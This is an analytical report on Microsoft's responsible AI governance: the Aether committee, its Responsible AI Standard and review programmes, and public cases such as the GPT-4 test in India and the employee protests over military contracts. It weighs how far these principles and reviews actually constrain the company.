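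Aether had its clearest influence outside the company through a 2019 project on media provenance, the record of where a photo, video or recording came from. Its researchers developed ways to certify that a file was authentic and unaltered. The project led Microsoft to found Project Origin with the BBC, the Canadian broadcaster CBC and *The New York Times*. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) followed, and it maintains a technical standard called Content Credentials. Horvitz counts more than 100 companies in the coalition.

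Under the standard, software attaches a signed record to a file, describing its origin and any edits, including whether AI generated or changed it. Other software can check the signature and detect later tampering. This works best for people who want to prove that their material is genuine. Someone spreading a fake can remove the record or never add one, so a missing record proves little. A valid record does not guarantee that the content is accurate, since a genuine photograph can carry a false caption. Microsoft now combines these records with watermarks, which are signals embedded in the content itself.

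Aether also organises Laser studies, in which experts from different parts of Microsoft spend weeks or months examining a new and potentially disruptive AI technology. They then report to senior leadership, recommending immediate safeguards and longer-term research. According to Horvitz, Laser teams studied early versions of GitHub Copilot and of OpenAI's language model GPT-4, and advised the product teams months before general release.

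The timing is the best thing about these studies, because developers can change a product more easily before customers depend on it. Horvitz calls the studies influential but does not describe any recommendation that a product team adopted or rejected. His account is therefore good evidence that Aether had early access to important systems, but much weaker evidence that it changed them.

### Whether Aether is still active

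Horvitz describes Aether in the present tense, as a committee that advises senior leadership, the Office of Responsible AI and engineering teams on new questions. His page is undated, but it mentions GPT-4, so he wrote or updated it in 2023 or later. In its 2025 report, Microsoft listed Aether as part of its responsible AI community, among teams that "carry out critical functions" in managing AI risks.

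The text of the 2026 report does not mention Aether. The passage on people and processes covers the Responsible AI Council, the division leaders, the Champs and the board committee. Microsoft also describes an Emerging Technologies programme, which the Office of Responsible AI launched in 2025 to examine new capabilities such as AI memory and agents that operate computers. The programme gives product teams guidance before formal policy exists, which is close to the advisory work that Aether kept in 2019.

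The omission does not prove that Microsoft has closed the committee, since a company can leave an advisory group out of a report, particularly one focused on formal procedures. ConductAtlas' *Microsoft Responsible AI Standard* (2026), an entry on a site that tracks companies' policy documents, records a Microsoft page that still named Aether in May 2026. This is modest evidence that the committee remains open, because old wording often stays on company websites. Aether probably still exists and advises, but Microsoft no longer presents it as a necessary part of how it reviews and releases AI products.

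## Whether the principles and the committee constrain Microsoft

Principles constrain a company only if they sometimes lead it to give up something it would otherwise have built or sold. The claim that Microsoft's principles and reviews do this rests on four premises:

1. The principles are specific enough to rule something out.
2. Someone checks products and deals against them.
3. An adverse finding can stop a sale or a release.
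4. People outside the company can tell whether this happens.

If the first three are true, Microsoft is under some real constraint. Without the fourth, nobody outside has much reason to believe it.

### Rules specific enough to forbid something

People who disagree about what is fair can all accept the principle that AI systems should treat everyone fairly, so on its own it forbids almost nothing. Brent Mittelstadt, a philosopher at the Oxford Internet Institute, made this point as part of a wider argument in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). Companies and governments were then publishing AI principles, about 85 sets in a few years according to the Berkeley study that VentureBeat reported on. Many of them resembled the principles of medical ethics.

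Mittelstadt argues that principles work in medicine because of four conditions that AI development lacks. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a duty to put it first, while developers work for companies with other interests. Doctors can also learn what good conduct looks like from their profession's long history. Medicine has proven methods for turning principles into practice, such as ethics committees. Finally, patients can sue a negligent doctor, and a licensing board can end the doctor's career.

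Microsoft's best reply is the Responsible AI Standard, which at least supplies a method for turning principles into practice. The 2022 version sorts 17 goals under the six principles. Fairness has three of them: similar quality of service for different demographic groups, similar allocation of resources and opportunities, and less output that stereotypes or demeans people. Each goal comes with requirements. For quality of service, a product team has to do roughly the following:

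- identify the groups that might get worse service, and check how well the data represent them;
- choose measures of performance, with a target minimum for each group and a target maximum for the gap between groups;
- test the system against those targets;
- rework the system if it misses them, or document what justifies the difference;
- tell customers about the gaps that remain.

The maximum gap gives the fairness principle a pass/fail threshold, which it lacked in 2018. The face analysis product that *Gender Shades* tested had a gap of 20.8 percentage points, so it would have failed under any lower maximum. But the Standard lets each team choose its own maximum. A team that chose 25 points could have passed the same product, unless a reviewer objected.

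Microsoft rebuilt the Standard for 2026 and now organizes it mainly by type of technology. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams took part. A Developer Chapter covers three categories of technology that Microsoft builds: models (such as the image generator MAI-Image-2), platform services (such as Foundry, on which customers build their own AI), and applications (such as Microsoft 365 Copilot). A new Deployer Chapter covers other companies' AI applications that Microsoft deploys.

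Core requirements apply to everything in a category. The first is to "know" the technology, which means working out whether any of its capabilities or uses need further assessment. Scenario requirements apply only in particular cases, including agents, the most capable models and emotionally sensitive conversations.

In the example of the bank's loan system, this arrangement divides responsibility within Microsoft better than the accountability principle did. The model team, the platform team and the application team would each have their own requirements. If Microsoft built the system specially for the bank, the rules on custom solutions would also apply. The Standard doesn't cover the bank's own conduct, because it binds only Microsoft.

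The new arrangement probably makes it easier for engineers to find the rules they must follow, and for Microsoft to change one rule without rewriting the rest. It also makes it harder for outsiders to trace what happened to a particular principle. Microsoft published each requirement of the 2022 Standard, whereas its 2026 report mostly describes how the new one is organised.

Neither version addresses Mittelstadt's points about aims and penalties. Microsoft's engineers still work for a company that profits from releasing products, and no licensing board can bar them from practice for ignoring the Standard. So the first premise is true of Microsoft's detailed rules, most clearly the list of restricted uses, but the six principles alone would rule out very little.

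### How much Microsoft checks

There is good evidence that Microsoft checks a lot of its AI work. The Sensitive Uses team has processed over 1,900 submissions since 2019, more than 450 of them between July 2025 and June 2026. The other 1,450 or so were spread over about six years, or roughly 240 a year, so the recent rate is nearly double the earlier average. More than 30 percent of the recent cases involved agents or similarly autonomous systems. Nearly 30 percent were systems built for particular customers, and about a fifth of those were in healthcare and life sciences.

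In the same year, Microsoft also put nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features through a separate review before release. Its AI Red Team, which attacks the company's systems to find weaknesses, carried out more than 100 operations in 2025.

Much of this still depends on what product teams report about themselves. Employees now answer a short set of factual questions about a project, and software uses the answers to assign it requirements. A wrong answer could give a risky project the wrong requirements. Microsoft says it has added quality control to catch such mistakes, but gives no error rate.

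In its account of the Sensitive Uses programme, Microsoft does not say how many submissions it refused, how many it approved unchanged, or how often executives overruled the reviewers. The omission matters because Microsoft could have approved all 450 submissions it reviewed.

But a refusal count alone would be hard to interpret. If reviewers refused only five projects in a year, they might be lax, or teams might have learned not to submit projects that would fail. Reviewers also change projects without refusing them, as they did with the radiology tool Smart Impression. It would be useful to know how many projects were refused, changed, approved as submitted and withdrawn. Microsoft presumably has these figures, since it can already break the cases down by industry.

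### Sales and products that Microsoft gave up

Horvitz made the best-known claim that adverse findings have consequences. On 9 April 2018, at a conference on AI and ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, he said that Aether "has teeth" and that "significant sales have been cut off". He said Microsoft had written limits on use into the terms of other deals, such as a ban on using its pattern recognition for face recognition. When GeekWire asked about this, Microsoft replied that Aether's job was to "identify, study and recommend" policies and practices, and gave no further details.

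CIO Dive later clarified its report of the same speech to reflect Horvitz's comments more accurately. The clarified version still says that Microsoft ended sales, but it describes the buyers as potential customers whose plans violated Microsoft's human rights commitments. This suggests that these were mostly deals Microsoft declined to complete. Horvitz makes a more modest claim on his website, writing that reviews led the company to decline or limit "specific customer engagements".

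Horvitz was in a position to know, and making this claim publicly would have been risky if it were false. But he was describing the success of a committee he chaired, and neither he nor Microsoft named a customer, a product or a sum. It is reasonable to believe that Microsoft lost some sales this way, but the number is unknown.

The Berkeley study adds two examples, neither of which is clearly a refusal. According to VentureBeat's summary of the study, Aether helped determine policy on the use of facial recognition in a US federal prison. This may be the law enforcement case in Microsoft's training course. If so, Aether limited a sale in the prison part of that case, and the traffic stops are the better example of a refusal. The second example is the internal policy Aether helped write on Defense Department contracts. VentureBeat does not report what, if anything, the policy forbids.

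The clearest case of constraint came in June 2022, when Microsoft released the new version of the Standard and announced that it would retire features of its Azure face service meant to infer people's emotions or estimate attributes such as age and gender. Microsoft explained that experts did not agree on what emotions are, that inferences from faces might not hold across regions and demographic groups, and that the features raised privacy concerns. It closed the features to new customers immediately and gave existing customers until 30 June 2023.

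This is stronger evidence than Horvitz's speech, because anyone could check that Microsoft had removed the features. But the principles worked slowly. Emotion recognition was already on sale in Microsoft's Cognitive Services when Horvitz spoke in 2018, and scientists had disputed the idea behind it for years. Microsoft also kept some of the technology for controlled use in its accessibility tools, such as Seeing AI. It is hard to know how much revenue the company gave up.

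### Releases that went ahead

Microsoft closed its Ethics and Society team in March 2023, as part of layoffs affecting 10,000 employees. The team had helped designers apply the principles to products, and had about 30 members at its peak in 2020. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reported that the company cut it to about seven in October 2022. Platformer obtained audio of a meeting held after that cut, in which John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, said the pressure from Nadella and Kevin Scott to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly was "very very high". He told the team at the time that it was not going away, but five months later he told the remaining members that it was being eliminated.

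Microsoft replied that over six years it had added people in product teams and the Office of Responsible AI who were accountable for putting the principles into practice. Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, still read the team's closure as a bad sign. Microsoft and Meyer could both be right. The team did not run the Sensitive Uses reviews, and these continued after it closed, so the closure does not show that Microsoft stopped checking. But former employees said that product teams often could not see how the central office's principles applied to their work, and that the team's job had been to explain this.

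Microsoft's response to one of the team's warnings bears more directly on the third premise. In 2022 the team's researchers tested Bing Image Creator, which used OpenAI's image model DALL-E, and found that a prompt with just an artist's name and a medium could produce pictures almost impossible to tell from the artist's own. They proposed blocking the names of living artists, or setting up a marketplace to sell an artist's work when users searched for the name. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in several countries. Microsoft says it did modify the tool before launch to address the concerns in the researchers' memo.

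These accounts are compatible, since Microsoft could have made other changes. In both accounts, the warning did not stop the release. The researchers had based part of their argument on the risk of bad publicity for Microsoft, which suggests they did not expect an appeal to the principles to be persuasive enough on its own.

In a more serious case, Microsoft skipped a required approval when it tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India in 2022. The approval was due from the Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft and OpenAI had set up jointly in 2021 to review the most capable models before their first release or deployment. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Warren and Trahan (2024), two members of the US Congress, describe how Microsoft first denied skipping the approval, then withdrew the denial after a former OpenAI employee spoke out and reporters pursued the story. *The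 Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, also reports that the test lacked the board's approval.

Microsoft's earlier public statements would not have alerted anyone. Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot Sydney* quoted the company as saying it had tested a chat feature based on "earlier models" in India since late 2020. Some later reports, such as Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), date Microsoft's admission to April 2026, but Warren and Trahan's August 2024 letter already mentions it.

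Microsoft has also written that GPT-4 went through the board's review, which may well be true of the version it released in 2023. But a review that finishes after members of the public have started using a model is not the advance check the company describes.

The India test shows that Microsoft could give users access to a model before a safety board had approved it. That board was separate from Aether and the Sensitive Uses programme, so the test does not show executives overruling either of them. Microsoft has not said publicly that anyone faced consequences.

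An adverse finding can therefore stop something at Microsoft, but the confirmed examples involve only individual customers and an ageing feature of one service. Image Creator and the India test both involved OpenAI's technology, which Microsoft's leaders were rushing to release. Microsoft's reviewers plausibly have real influence over ordinary business and much less over its main strategic bet, but there are too few public cases to be sure.

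### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can test a product without Microsoft's permission, as Buolamwini and Gebru did. The company has also made more testing possible. In the year covered by the 2026 report, it worked with ten outside firms on general AI risks, and with eight firms and government institutes on dangers such as biological and cyber weapons. Since January 2026 it has published 20 documents describing the capabilities and limits of particular applications and platforms. But when Microsoft refuses a sale, there is no product to test. Outsiders also can't tell from a finished product whether reviewers asked for a change and were overruled.

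Some of Microsoft's own employees complained of much the same problem in an anonymous open letter published on 12 October 2018. They asked the company not to bid for JEDI, a ten-year Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Microsoft submitted its bid the same day and told Computer Weekly that it could not verify the letter (*Microsoft staff allegedly pen open letter urging firm to drop bid*). Medium, which hosted the letter, confirmed that Microsoft employees had written it (The Hill, *Microsoft employees urge company not to pursue $10 billion Pentagon contract*), but nobody has said how many.

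Microsoft employees protesting the company's bid for JEDI, a military contract, listed the six principles and accused executives of betraying them for "short-term profits". They asked how workers would know if someone was using the services they build to "aid profiling, surveillance, or killing", according to Gizmodo's *Employees Protest Microsoft Bid for Huge Military Contract*. Defense One's *Microsoft bids on JEDI, declares commitment to DOD tech* (2018) reports that they also asked for guidelines on which uses were "off the table".

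The charge that Microsoft betrayed its AI principles is weak, because none of the six mentions weapons or armies. A missile guidance system could be reliable, secure and well documented, with a named officer accountable for it. This omission makes the employees' request for guidelines much stronger. Washington Technology's *JEDI bid draws ire of Microsoft employees* (2018) says the group wanted principles modelled on Google's, which at the time ruled out AI for weapons. Google had just declined to bid for JEDI, partly because it could not be sure the contract fitted its principles and partly because it could not meet some of the requirements. Google dropped its weapons commitment in 2025, so a specific rule may not last, but outsiders could see the change.

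Brad Smith answered two weeks later in Microsoft's *Technology and the US military* (2018). He wrote that the company would give the US military its best technology, and that employees who objected could look for work on other teams. He argued that military ethics is an old subject, that elected civilians and the courts control the American armed forces, and that a company that withdrew would have less say in how the military used AI.

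These are serious arguments, though the last would be stronger with an example of Microsoft changing a military project from within. But Smith did not rule out any use or mention the six principles or Aether, although he had co-founded the committee. Later that year he repeated the commitment and added "Full stop", according to MSPoweruser's *Despite employee objections Microsoft confirm they will provide the US military*. Microsoft won JEDI in 2019, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in 2021.

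Employees protested again in 2019, over a $480 million contract to supply the army with headsets based on Microsoft's HoloLens. This time, according to a news report carried by Techyes, they criticised Aether by name, calling it "not robust enough to prevent weapons development", and asked for an external ethics board. Microsoft did not publish enough to show whether Aether approved the contract, objected and was overruled, or never reviewed it.

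The World Economic Forum's *Responsible Use of Technology* (2021), a case study of Microsoft written with the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University, is much more favourable. Green and Lim, who summarised its findings, report that Microsoft had adopted or begun to adopt most of the practices that the Markkula Center recommended in 2018. One team working on computer vision and augmented reality had made responsible AI part of its members' performance goals. Green and Lim also credit the company's tools and values with making some products more responsible than they might otherwise have been.

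The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' announcement, *Ethics Center, WEF, Microsoft Partner to Model Responsible Tech*, lists Microsoft as a partner, so the study was not an independent audit. The World Economic Forum's page lists only the Markkula Center as a collaborator, but the researchers could hardly have learned about staff performance goals without Microsoft's help. They set out to collect lessons for other firms, so they had little reason to look for sales that Microsoft should have refused. The study is good evidence that the tools and procedures existed in 2021, but weak evidence that they changed what Microsoft sold. Green and Lim praise several tools, including Judgment Call, a role-playing game for imagining how a product might harm people. The Ethics and Society team designed the game, and Microsoft closed that team two years after the study came out.
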